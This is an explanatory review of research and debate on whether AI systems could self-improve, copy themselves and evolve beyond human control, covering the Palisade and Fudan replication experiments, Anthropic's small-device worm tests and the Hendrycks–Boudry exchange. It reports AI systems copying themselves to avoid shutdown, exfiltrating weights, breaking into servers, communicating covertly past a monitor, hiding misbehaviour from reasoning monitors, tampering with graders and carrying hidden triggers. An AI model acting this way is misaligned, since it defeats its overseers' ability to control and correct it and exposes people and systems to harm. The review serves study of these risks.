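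A second memory experiment gave seven leading models records of past conversations and the ratings that followed. In more than 60 percent of cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro copied what had earned good ratings at the expense of the user or the business. One agent had learned that patients responded well to reassurance, and advised a person who had been shot to take deep breaths. The researchers wrote the 40 test histories themselves, so the figure indicates how easily memory can mislead a model but does not measure how often real histories do.

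Changing the model had similar effects. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves on tasks they created, and all of them became less safe. Safety declined gradually over runs of 200 training steps, with a test every ten steps. An agent trained to use a computer lost its caution about phishing websites and began to follow harmful instructions it had previously refused.

The tool results are harder to interpret. Agents created and reused tools with possible vulnerabilities in over 76 percent of cases, and failed to reject malicious tools from the internet nearly 93 percent of the time. The second figure measures how badly agents vet outside code, not a decline caused by self-improvement. That weakness is still important in a system that looks for new tools by itself.

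Gong and colleagues gather other experimental findings in their review of "evolutionary safety", their term for the study of whether a system stays safe as it builds on its own earlier changes. Some findings concern what later versions inherit. Models trained to misbehave in response to a hidden cue kept doing so after further safety training. A model can also pass a trait to another through training data that never mentions the trait. Other findings concern what selection encourages. Models that learned to exploit their score in reinforcement learning went on to misbehave in other ways. In one experiment, repeated feedback on a task led agents to develop covert ways of communicating, although their underlying models did not change. They leaked confidential information even though a monitor was reading their messages.

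Most of these experiments involve one update or one kind of transfer rather than a system that repeatedly improves itself. Gong and colleagues caution that these experiments do not by themselves establish that harm builds up over successive versions. Finding the same fault in several descendants also does not prove that they inherited it, because they may all have been exposed to the same bad data.

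Gong and colleagues propose starting two copies of a system from the same state, letting one keep changing while freezing part of the other, and testing both with the same outside evaluator. They also propose removing a harmful memory while keeping everything the system has since built from it. If the harmful behaviour persists, deleting the original memory was not enough.

They also suggest recording the candidates that selection rejects. Suppose two versions are equally likely to be proposed, and they take harmful actions in 10 and 30 percent of tests. The average is 20 percent, so a selection rule that always picks the second adds 10 percentage points. Developers could use this calculation to tell whether they need a better way of generating changes or a better score for selecting among them. The calculation requires testing the rejected versions too, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's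 archive keeps only agents that can still edit code.

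## Evidence on AI systems copying themselves outside human control

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided where every copy ran. To evolve outside human control, software would have to copy itself onto new machines, and the copies would have to keep running without help, even if people tried to remove them. The copies would also have to differ in ways that their own copies inherited. For selection to act on those differences, they would have to affect how many copies each program left.

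Most tests of self-replication in AI systems check only whether a system can copy itself, not whether its copies vary. Software that copied itself but never varied would be an ordinary computer worm. It could do great harm, but every copy would behave like the first, so selection could not make it harder to control.

### Copying with permission

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training. To copy itself, an agent must get access to a second computer, move its weights and harness there, and start them. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures the necessary skills separately, including obtaining resources, getting hold of the weights, starting a model on new hardware, and keeping it running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had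 a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of RepliBench's 20 kinds of task.

That standard is lenient, since an agent that succeeded in only 7 percent of attempts would meet it. RepliBench also never requires an agent to complete the whole sequence. An agent with a 50 percent chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four only about 6 percent of the time. The institute later reported that measured self-replication ability rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. It saw no model spontaneously try to copy itself.

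Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University tested the whole process of self-replication in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They put 32 language models into the same harness and told each resulting system to replicate itself in a separate environment on the same physical server. A trial succeeded if the copied model and its agent program were both running there within a time limit of 40 minutes or two hours, and answered a greeting.

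Each of the 32 systems had ten trials, and 11 copied themselves at least once. The best two each succeeded seven times, and one with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times. Some of the other 21 may also be able to copy themselves, since a system that could do so a quarter of the time would still fail all ten trials about 6 percent of the time.

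Pan and colleagues gave the systems considerable help by telling them to replicate, giving them login details for the target, and storing a script for starting the model among their files. The systems still had to work out the procedure and deal with the lack of software that the researchers had deliberately left out. But they did not have to break in anywhere, and success did not require the copy to make another copy.

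Pan and colleagues also report cases in which a system working on another task learned that people planned to shut it down and copied itself without being explicitly told to. These cases are evidence about whether a system would try to spread, but the success rates above come from systems that the researchers had told to copy themselves.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that their own systems could complete only a few of the important steps of copying themselves. Pan and colleagues suspect that those tests understated what the models could do, but could not check because the companies had not published enough detail about their harnesses.

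### Copying after a break-in

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research withheld the login details, so their agents had to break into a web server and install a working copy of a model on it. The researchers had built the server with a single simple flaw. The table shows how often the agents produced a copy that ran and answered requests.

| Model in charge | Model it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
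|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% (2 of 36) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% (29 of 36) | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% (0 of 47) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% |

The two Claude models are nine months apart, and the two GPT models are seven months apart. None of the four could copy itself, because their weights stay on company servers, so the researchers had them install a Qwen model instead. Their scores therefore measure how well they can spread another model. To spread itself, a Claude or GPT model would also have to get its own weights off the company's servers.

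Breaking in was often easier than getting a copy working. Claude Opus 4.5 took full control of the server in all 37 runs in which it did not refuse, but got a copy working in only six of them.

Unlike Pan and colleagues, the Palisade team also tested whether copies could make further copies. They saved the state of a successful copy and started it against a new server, where it succeeded in 9 percent of runs. At the next server, the success rate was 6 percent, excluding the many runs in which the model refused. In a separate demonstration, an agent in Canada received one prompt, and its copies spread in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. However, the researchers had rented the machines, built a flaw into each target, and arranged for each copy to find the next target.

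Security experts doubted that this kind of self-replication would work on ordinary networks. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and expects much less alarming results on company networks with even moderate monitoring. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Watkins, another expert, points out that moving a large model produces far more suspicious traffic than moving a small worm. The larger Qwen model is about 119 gigabytes.

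Air and colleagues concede most of this. Their servers had no defensive layers and stored login details where real servers rarely do. But AI systems are getting better at breaking in. Air and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found and exploited real flaws and escaped a restricted environment. So the objection that the targets were too easy may become outdated sooner than the objection that large models are conspicuous and need scarce hardware.

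### Small models on cheap devices

In October 2026, Anthropic raised the possibility that AI models could copy themselves without data-centre hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, argue that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. A company can switch off a large model in its data centre, but no company controls where a small open-weight model runs, because anyone can download its weights.

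In one experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In another, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. The split model produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second, so a 500-token reply would take about 21 minutes.

A third experiment tested whether an AI worm could spread between devices. The researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices, put the worm on one, and instructed it to find the others and install a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. It reached seven in the remaining trial, according to a Chinese account, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). Smaller models could do many of the steps but not complete the whole sequence.

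The researchers had let anyone access the simulated devices without a password. Zhou and Freeman therefore call the result an upper bound on real-world success, according to the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). GLM-5.2 was also too big for the simulated devices, so it directed the copying from a separate server and spread a smaller model. Turning off that server would presumably have stopped the copying, so the experiment is a poor demonstration of a replicator that nobody can switch off.

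The warning about the coming months is a forecast. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. That model would still have to run on hardware like the television boxes and get into devices that people had not deliberately left open.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the targets required no login. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, quotes him as saying the experiment "was engineered to succeed". Kurtzer is right that nobody showed a small model copying itself from start to finish. But the instruction to spread matters less than it may seem, because a criminal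 could give the same instruction.

### Whether the copies would last

A population of copies grows only if each one makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone removes it. At the 6 percent success rate in the last stage of the Palisade chains, a copy would have to attack about 17 suitable machines to make one new copy. Air and colleagues say each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attacks would take less than a day. They also cite a median of ten days before organizations detect an intruder.

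Time may therefore be less of a problem than finding targets. Few machines on the internet have the chips these models need, and every target in the experiments was supplied in advance. Air and colleagues think finding machines that are both suitable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle to spreading in the real world. Nobody was defending their servers, so the experiments also do not show how long copies would survive if people tried to remove them.

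Cheap devices are much more common but much weaker. Zhou and Freeman expect a population of small replicators to double every few days. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become two million in about nine weeks, roughly the peak size of Kimwolf, a real network of hijacked devices. 华尔街见闻 reports the researchers' estimate that a network of that size would have about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Renting that much would cost $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give. Such a population could become very hard to eradicate without becoming very powerful. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make devices more secure but also prepare for a world where replicators are "here to stay".

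It is also uncertain whether an AI system would start spreading by itself. Air and colleagues review several experiments in which models tried to copy themselves in response to particular pressures. In one, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials after training on documents that said its developers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5 percent in the control condition. This result and the absence of spontaneous attempts in the AI Security Institute's tests suggest that current models rarely try to copy themselves without a specific trigger. However, a person could still launch a replicator that would not start spreading by itself.

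### Whether copies vary and selection acts on them

Nolan reports that in Zhou and Freeman's tests, small models left useful notes for later copies, and the success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as high as 84 percent in later ones. This is inherited change, because later copies start with information that the first did not have. It does not require selection, since a single line of copies could improve this way without competing with any other. Notes can also pass on faults, as SE-Agent's stored strategies did when they weakened its refusals.

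Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tests inheritance and selection directly. An AI that copies its weights exactly produces identical offspring, which cannot evolve. Hintze therefore built tiny language models that reproduce through a text called the genome. The genome is a program that trains a new model to write out the same genome. Any errors the model makes in copying it become mutations in its offspring.

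In the simplest version, Hintze took 20 offspring from each of three successive models. Of these 60, 43 were exact copies and 17 had lethal mutations. To see whether harmless mutations are inherited, Hintze added comments that the computer ignores. One model changed the word "ever" in a comment to "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring inherited the change.

Hintze then started a population of 100 with a deliberately poor replicator. Only 5.5 percent of its offspring were exact copies. Each model had the same amount of computing, so those that copied themselves with less computing and fewer errors left more working offspring. Within 16 generations, copying accuracy reached 92 percent, mainly because two mutations spread through the population. The copies therefore varied, inherited variations, and underwent selection. But Hintze's software supplied the computing and ran every step in a sandbox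 without network access, so the experiment does not show that such models could survive elsewhere.

An earlier version shows how a fixed criterion can fail in such a population. It chose parents by how fast they replicated. One mutant replicated very fast because it hardly trained its offspring, and it took 99 of the 100 places for parents. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

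Hintze let models copy their weights with small random changes, and the models evolved poorly. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, selecting models for skill at a simple game. The average score of the working models rose from 50 percent to at most 60 percent. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because damage accumulated in the code for copying. Twelve others survived by evolving a change that switched mutation off, after which they copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving. When Hintze ran 80 more populations and gave zero fitness to any child identical to its parent, all of them died out.

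Hintze also tested a larger model, Qwen3-0.6B, though it is still one of the smallest pre-trained language models in general use. The model taught an untrained copy, its child, from its own output. The child learned to reproduce the genome well, but after about two days on a data-centre chip it had only about a third of its parent's above-chance performance on standard tests. Evolution would require repeating this process for many children in each generation.

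Copying a current large model exactly therefore takes few resources but produces no variation. Rebuilding the model does produce variation, but loses much of what the original had learned. Hintze mentions a third option, copying the weights and then training the copy further on inherited data that can change, but did not test it. Self-modifying agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine may also avoid this problem, because copies of an agent could share the same weights but differ in their code or notes. None of the tests of self-copying agents examined whether selection would act on such differences outside a laboratory.

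### What viruses and worms have evolved

Computer viruses and worms have copied themselves outside their authors' control for decades, so they provide a natural experiment. Some have survived for years despite efforts to remove them. A polymorphic virus also changes the appearance of its code with each copy so that scanners will not recognize it. But its author wrote the scheme for these changes, and the virus's behavior stays the same. There is no well-known case of a worm gaining a new way into computers through random mutation.

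One reason is that computers copy files almost perfectly, so mutations are rare. Another is that code is brittle, as Hintze's 17 lethal mutations illustrate. New abilities also tend to need many changes at once. If an ability required ten particular bytes in a row, a random ten-byte string would match about once in 10^24 tries.

A human author can make all ten changes together after reading about a newly discovered flaw. Authors also copy what worked in earlier malware and abandon what failed. Malware has changed a great deal over the years, mostly because people redesigned it. Even among the variants that spread best, selection can produce little further change unless somebody writes the next version.

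Boudry, the critic to whom Müller and colleagues replied, infers from the history of malware that defenders can keep pace with self-copying software. Defenders have kept most computers usable, which gives his inference limited support, but they have not eliminated worms, and people are still building networks like Kimwolf. Defenders also had an advantage that may not last. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues explain that a traditional worm such as WannaCry exploits flaws chosen in advance, so patching those flaws can stop it.

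A common reply to Boudry is that capable agents could redesign themselves, so they would no longer depend on lucky mutations or human authors, the two things that have limited malware. Guan and colleagues built a worm that can partly do this. It uses language models running on the computers it has captured to devise a different attack for each new target, so patching one flaw would not necessarily stop it.

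Adapting to a target is different from evolving. A worm could attack every computer in a different way and still pass on the same program. It would evolve only if its copies kept what they had learned and some therefore spread more than others. The reply to Boudry is still important, because a worm that adapts without evolving could defeat defences designed for fixed programs, but it is weaker as an argument that selection will make software steadily harder to control. Defenders can also use capable agents to find and repair flaws, so the history of malware is an uncertain guide to whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

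### The "digital proto-life" scenarios

Software might also spread without breaking into anything, if people find it useful or profitable to keep. Karl T. Ulrich, of the University of Pennsylvania, explores this in a 2026 article in the journal *AI and Ethics*. Ulrich argues that cloud platforms, shared open-source code and cryptocurrency incentives already provide replication, variation and differences in fitness, and illustrates where this could lead with three stories about "digital proto-life":

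- "Lamarck" concerns coding agents that modify themselves.
- "Remora" concerns companion chatbots that seek resources.
- "Mycelium" concerns trading bots that operate through companies governed partly by software.

In these stories, software accumulates money for computing, emotional influence over users, and legal power without ever becoming generally intelligent.

The security experiments above rest on the assumption that people will want to remove the copies, but a lonely user might pay to keep a companion chatbot running. A variant that made users more attached to it could then become more common, even if that harmed them. This kind of selection would not require anyone to break into a computer, and every user would be acting voluntarily.

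The article is a scenario exercise, however, and Ulrich calls the method exploratory. Such scenarios can show how known mechanisms might combine, but not how often this happens or how likely it is. If a scenario needs five independent events, each with an even chance, its probability is about 3 percent, however plausible each event seems. The claim that software is "already evolving" also needs care, because a company that drops its less profitable chatbots is acting as a breeder and can stop. To show that software is evolving outside human control, researchers would have to find software that pays for its own computing, passes on its changes, and keeps spreading after its operators try to shut it down.

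Ulrich proposes four ways to steer such evolution: limits on replication rates, a public register of vulnerabilities in self-modifying code, safety levels like those for laboratories that handle germs, and supervised trials whose rules adapt over time. The replication limits are modelled on epidemiologists' R0, the average number of people one infected person infects in a population without immunity. For software, the threshold would be an average of one new copy per existing copy. A regulator could apply this limit to chatbots that run on known cloud services, but copies on hijacked devices would be much harder to count.

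Safety levels would be easier to apply because they would cover experiments before anything escaped. Hintze's work shows why even very small models might need them. Tiny replicators take little computing power to evolve, and Hintze warns that people could already evolve one to exploit a security weakness instead of to play a simple game.

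## Arguments from animal breeding and natural selection

Nobody has yet shown AI systems evolving outside human control, so predictions about how they would behave rely heavily on biology. Some writers compare AI with wild species, where natural selection has often favoured aggression and deceit. Others compare it with dogs and crops, which people have bred for their own purposes for thousands of years. These comparisons lead to very different forecasts, although the writers agree on most of the biology.

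### Competition among developers

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition among companies and armed forces already subjects AI to natural selection, and that this will probably make the most influential systems selfish.

The argument starts from the geneticist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI development meets all three. Companies offer many different systems, build new ones from the code, data and designs of old ones, and imitate whatever succeeds. A system doesn't have to copy itself for its design to spread. In Hendrycks's example, users abandoned Internet Explorer, and Microsoft based its next browser, Edge, on the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

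Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system's own information spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense. An AI that takes over a person's job is often selfish in this sense too, so the term covers a good deal of ordinary automation.

Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish AI systems. If one company tells its agents never to break the law and another tells its agents only not to get caught, the second company's agents have more options and will tend to earn more. To save money, companies will drop human checks that have found no errors for months. A system deeply embedded in a company's daily work is also more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off. A careful developer cannot prevent this alone, because less scrupulous developers' agents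 would outcompete its own. Altruism can evolve under conditions such as kinship and the return of favours, but Hendrycks doubts that these would protect people from systems that no longer needed human help.

The evidence that this is already happening comes mostly from the history of AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and could learn other games too, but people understood its decisions less well. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not foreseen, including some dangerous ones. With each change, performance improved and people understood the systems less. This supports the claim that competition rewards performance over transparency. It does not support the stronger claim about selfishness, since AlphaZero is harder to explain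 than Deep Blue but no harder to switch off.

### Domestication as the better comparison

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds became docile, because people killed aggressive dogs or did not let them breed. Boudry and Friederich conclude that Hendrycks relies on two meanings of natural selection. The broad meaning, which AI satisfies, includes breeding, but the tendency towards selfishness comes from a narrower kind of selection that nobody guides.

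Boudry and Friederich also point out that, unlike in typical biological evolution, AI developers borrow ideas from competitors, which tangles lines of descent, and sometimes redesign a system in one step. Tangled lineages offer little reassurance, since bacteria also exchange genes, which helps antibiotic resistance spread. Boudry and Friederich put most weight on the fact that people with some foresight decide which systems to keep.

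Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Current AI systems are thoroughly domesticated. OpenAI decided to build GPT-5; it did not emerge from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. AI would become feral if it began copying itself without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that, given variation and many generations of competition, feral AI could evolve to preserve itself, seek dominance and resist being switched off.

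Boudry and Friederich do not equate "domesticated" with "safe". People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI to kill. They expect that an AI system in charge of its own improvement would choose changes with foresight, and so would not undergo blind selection either. That is plausible, but the outcome still depends on the standard used to judge the changes. In Lo and Zhao's model of agent-directed evolution, agents that search deliberately still converge on the wrong behaviour if their evaluator has the wrong target.

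The remaining disagreement with Hendrycks is about whether market competition makes breeders choose badly. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation, where safety has improved alongside competition. Passengers avoid airlines they think unsafe, and the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer. They concede that AI differs from both. A regulator can list the main ways a reactor might fail, but AI has too many uses for a comparable list. Developers also understand AI systems less well than engineers understand aircraft. Traditional plant breeders had a similarly limited understanding of their plants and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

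Whether rule-breaking AI agents spread depends on how often they are caught. If agents willing to break rules earned 5 percent more than others, and companies expanded their use of each type in proportion to its earnings, rule-breakers would grow from 1 percent of all agents to half in about 94 rounds. But if regulators found and withdrew more than about 4.8 percent of them in each round, their share would shrink. Aviation resembles the second case, because a crash is public and investigators look for its cause. An AI agent that quietly misleads a customer may never be caught, so aviation's success is a weak guide to markets in which harm is hard to see.

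### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry renewed the argument in April 2026 in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their breeder and ecosystem scenarios closely match domesticated and feral evolution, but they think breeding protects less than Boudry and Friederich suppose. Boudry quotes their objections at length and answers them in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. Quillette published another version of the essay in May as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and the *Proceedings* published a shorter one in July with a reply from the three scientists.

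The main objection in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* is that farmers selected for traits that did not affect their ability to control an animal's reproduction. A cow that gives more milk, for example, is no better at escaping. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control other species. Developers who keep selecting for it may eventually lose control of the AI.

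Boudry replies that developers have made chess programs more capable for decades, and that these programs now far surpass the best human players without having become any harder to control. The example shows that greater ability need not bring a tendency to escape control. It is less informative about a system that writes software and talks to people, because some of the skills that make such a system useful, unlike skill at chess, would also help it evade its operators' control.

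The Price equation, introduced earlier, makes the disagreement more precise. When breeders select for ability, the average of another trait changes only if that trait is correlated with reproductive success. Suppose that AI systems in the abler half of a population leave an average of 1.2 descendants each, and the rest leave 0.8. If both halves obey a command to shut down 97 percent of the time, selection for ability leaves obedience unchanged. If the abler half obeys 95 percent of the time and the other half 99 percent, average obedience falls from 97 to 96.6 percent in one generation. If those two rates are reversed, it rises to 97.4 percent.

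Neither side has measured this relationship. Boudry cites an argument by Will Rinehart that newer models do better on alignment tests, which would suggest that ability and good behaviour have so far risen together. But a system that behaved well only during tests would also score well, much as Ofria's digital organisms did when they stopped replicating in the test environment. Müller and colleagues say in their reply that usefulness trades off against controllability, which seems likely for some traits. An agent that asks for permission before every step is easy to supervise but slow, and customers may prefer one that asks less often.

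Boudry also claims more generally that a drive for self-preservation or dominance must either be programmed or arise over thousands of generations of blind selection. Many AI safety researchers disagree. They think such behaviour could arise in almost any capable agent that pursues a goal, because an agent that has been switched off cannot achieve anything. This idea, known as instrumental convergence, does not depend on evolution, and Boudry considers it weak and speculative. If it is right, however, breeders could get systems that resist control without selecting for resistance.

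### Many breeders

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that Boudry and Friederich imagine a single breeder in charge. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify the model, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. The three scientists think this looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. A company may select for docility, a platform may later select for whatever keeps people watching, and criminals may select for the ability to attack.

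Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from the choices of thousands of people, many of whom had no long-term plan. Their different preferences led in different directions, and Boudry thinks a similar variety of aims would make it less likely that all AI became selfish in the same way. A chatbot designed to be addictive may do great harm, as cigarettes do, but the harm comes from the designer's pursuit of profit, not from blind evolution.

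This is a reasonable answer about what AI will typically be like, but not about the chance that some system escapes, because a single careless breeder could let one out. If each of 1,000 independent groups had a 0.1 percent chance per year of releasing a self-copying system, the chance of at least one release in a given year would be about 63 percent. Having many breeders also makes it harder to end a dangerous line, since all of them would have to agree to stop. So people may still choose every trait, as Boudry says, without anyone being able to stop the process.

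The same distinction matters for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which the April paper describes as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry objects that researchers chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which agents become parents. He is right, and an outer program also controlled the copying, so this system is a poor example of feral evolution. But choosing the benchmarks did not give researchers full control over the traits favoured. People also set GenProg's tests, and a program still got a perfect score after deleting the correct answers.

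### Judging AI by its behaviour

Breeders can usually see only what an AI system does, which biologists would call its phenotype. Müller and colleagues argue that this makes rare catastrophic failures easy to miss. If a system did something disastrous in one of every 100,000 tasks, it would have a 99 percent chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure. Testers would need about 300,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. If people gave the system a million tasks a day, it would fail about ten times a day. Tests are even less useful if the failure depends on a trigger that nobody thinks to include.

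In *What Does AI Want?*, a response to their reply, the philosopher Boudry accepts that testing behaviour carries some risk but says that this was true of all breeding until recently. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. The comparison leaves out the number of copies. A breeder who overlooks a rare defect in a puppy has one bad dog, and other breeders can learn from it, whereas a company that overlooks a defect in an AI model may have a million copies with that defect running at once.

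Deception makes behaviour an even less reliable guide. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that AI systems already deceive, and that some still have hidden triggers after ordinary safety training. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive, because they learned from human writing and continue a story about a dishonest machine the way such stories usually go. In biology, a deceiver's genes spread because the deception works, but a language model gets no such benefit. Companies also retrain models they catch deceiving, so Boudry expects selection to work against deception.

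However, companies can select only against the deception they detect. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalized models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Hendrycks describes a milder version of the same problem. People reward a model for answers they believe to be true, so when they are mistaken, they reward it for agreeing with them. In both cases, a feedback loop preserves misleading behaviour even though the model has no interest in its own survival.

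Boudry's distinction between real and apparent deception also matters less for safety than for biology. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their effort understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This behavior was harmful whatever the agents wanted. It does not contradict Boudry's account of evolution, because it did not result from many generations of blind selection.

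Müller and colleagues take a similar position in their reply. They argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training, and that this could help the systems copy themselves with inherited variation. They add that systems have already copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and by breaking into other computers. They acknowledge that this copying did not result from evolution. It is evidence that one requirement for feral AI is getting easier to meet, but the experiments they cite did not test whether selection acted on differences between the copies.

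### Containment that selects for evasion

If self-copying software escaped, people would try to remove it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that imperfect removal would favour the copies best at avoiding it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this point.

Suppose defenders remove 99 percent of ordinary copies in each round, and 20 new copies then replace each survivor. A million ordinary copies would fall to 10,000 and then grow to 200,000, a fifth of the original number. Now suppose a rare variant hides better, so defenders catch only 90 percent of its copies. One in ten survives and is replaced by 20, so the variant doubles each round. The table starts with ten copies of the variant.

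| Round | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000,010 |
| 1 | 200,000 | 20 | 200,020 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 80 | 8,080 |
| 5 | 320 | 320 | 640 |
| 7 | 13 | 1,280 | 1,293 |
| 10 | 0 | 10,240 | 10,240 |
| 17 | 0 | 1,310,720 | 1,310,720 |

Defenders reduce the number of copies by more than 99.9 percent in the first five rounds, but half of the remaining copies are then evasive. By round 17 there are more copies than at the start, and the method that removed nearly all of the original software no longer stops its descendants. This can happen without any copy planning or knowing that defenders exist.

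The calculation also shows that imperfect removal can still succeed, although it always gives evasion some advantage. If each survivor leaves 20 copies, a variant shrinks whenever defenders remove more than 95 percent of it. Had they caught 96 percent of the evasive copies, these would still have become a larger share of the population, but their number would have fallen by a fifth in each round. Evasion may also slow copying. If hiding took so much computing that each survivor left only eight copies, the evasive variant would shrink even if defenders missed a tenth of it.

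Much also depends on whether an evasive variant exists. Suppose that none does at first, but that one new copy in a million is evasive. If defenders remove 99 percent of ordinary copies, the original million produce about 250,000 more before dying out, including an average of 0.25 evasive copies. If defenders remove 96 percent, the population takes longer to die out and produces about four million copies, including an average of about four evasive ones. A strong early response therefore gives evasive variants fewer chances to arise. This is more encouraging for software that copies itself exactly than for agents that can rewrite their own code.

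Boudry expects escaped AI to lead to an arms race instead of a final defeat. Defenders would notice the evasive variant, learn to recognize it, and reduce its numbers. In the example, if they learned to catch 99 percent of evasive copies by round 10, they would face about 10,000 copies and could begin cutting that number fivefold each round. If they took until round 30, they would face more than ten billion, assuming that enough computers existed. The history of computer viruses suggests that defenders can usually respond in time, but human authors made most of the changes to those viruses.

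Boudry also observes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. This is less reassuring about software that can maintain itself than about a parasite that needs its host. In Lo and Zhao's model of human–AI coevolution, AI lineages that rely entirely on people to restore them after failures cannot drive human numbers to zero, because fewer people restore fewer systems and the AI population shrinks too. Lineages that can restore themselves do not have this limit. In one set of 1,000 simulations with such lineages, all starting from the same state and differing only in when failures occurred, people secured lasting growth within ten human generations in 52 percent of runs. Lo and Zhao present these results as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Boudry notes another exception, that humans drove several large animals to extinction, but expects domesticated AI systems to help defend people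 against feral ones.

Escaped software would also begin with the habits its breeders had given it. Lo and Zhao simulated what happens when human control ends and selection begins to favour less helpful systems. Helpful behaviour averaged at least 87 percent of the total during the first 50 AI generations, but in the long run it fell to between 20 and 48 percent. The median time to approach that level was 600 to 2,200 generations, which would be only about one to three months if each generation took an hour. Early in the decline, people might mistake good behaviour for proof that the escaped systems were safe.

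### What comparisons with biology can establish

A biological comparison is most useful when the mechanism does not depend on the organisms' chemistry. Nothing in the containment example is specific to bacteria, so antibiotic resistance is a good guide to which way selection would push self-copying software, but a poor guide to how fast. Bacteria mutate constantly, ordinary software almost never does, and self-modifying agents might produce well-designed changes. To learn how much of a threat evolution poses, researchers would need to measure how often copies change, how many new copies each one makes, and how reliably defenders remove them.

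Individual cases can also disprove a general claim. Dogs show that competition to reproduce does not always produce aggression. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of rabies, a virus that manipulates mammals without any intelligence, so an evolving system need not be intelligent to be dangerous. Neither case can be used to estimate how likely AI is to become docile or dangerous. Rabies evolved through selection in living hosts, and dogs could not read about how they were being bred, as an AI might.

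The exchange over COVID-19 became mostly an argument about virology and did not help to estimate how soon software might evolve by itself. In their April paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, while people have controlled the reproduction of AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that the routes by which new diseases reach people were known before the pandemic, and that stricter rules could have constrained them. Boudry then doubted that anyone had known all the routes, since many epidemiologists had considered influenza the most likely threat.

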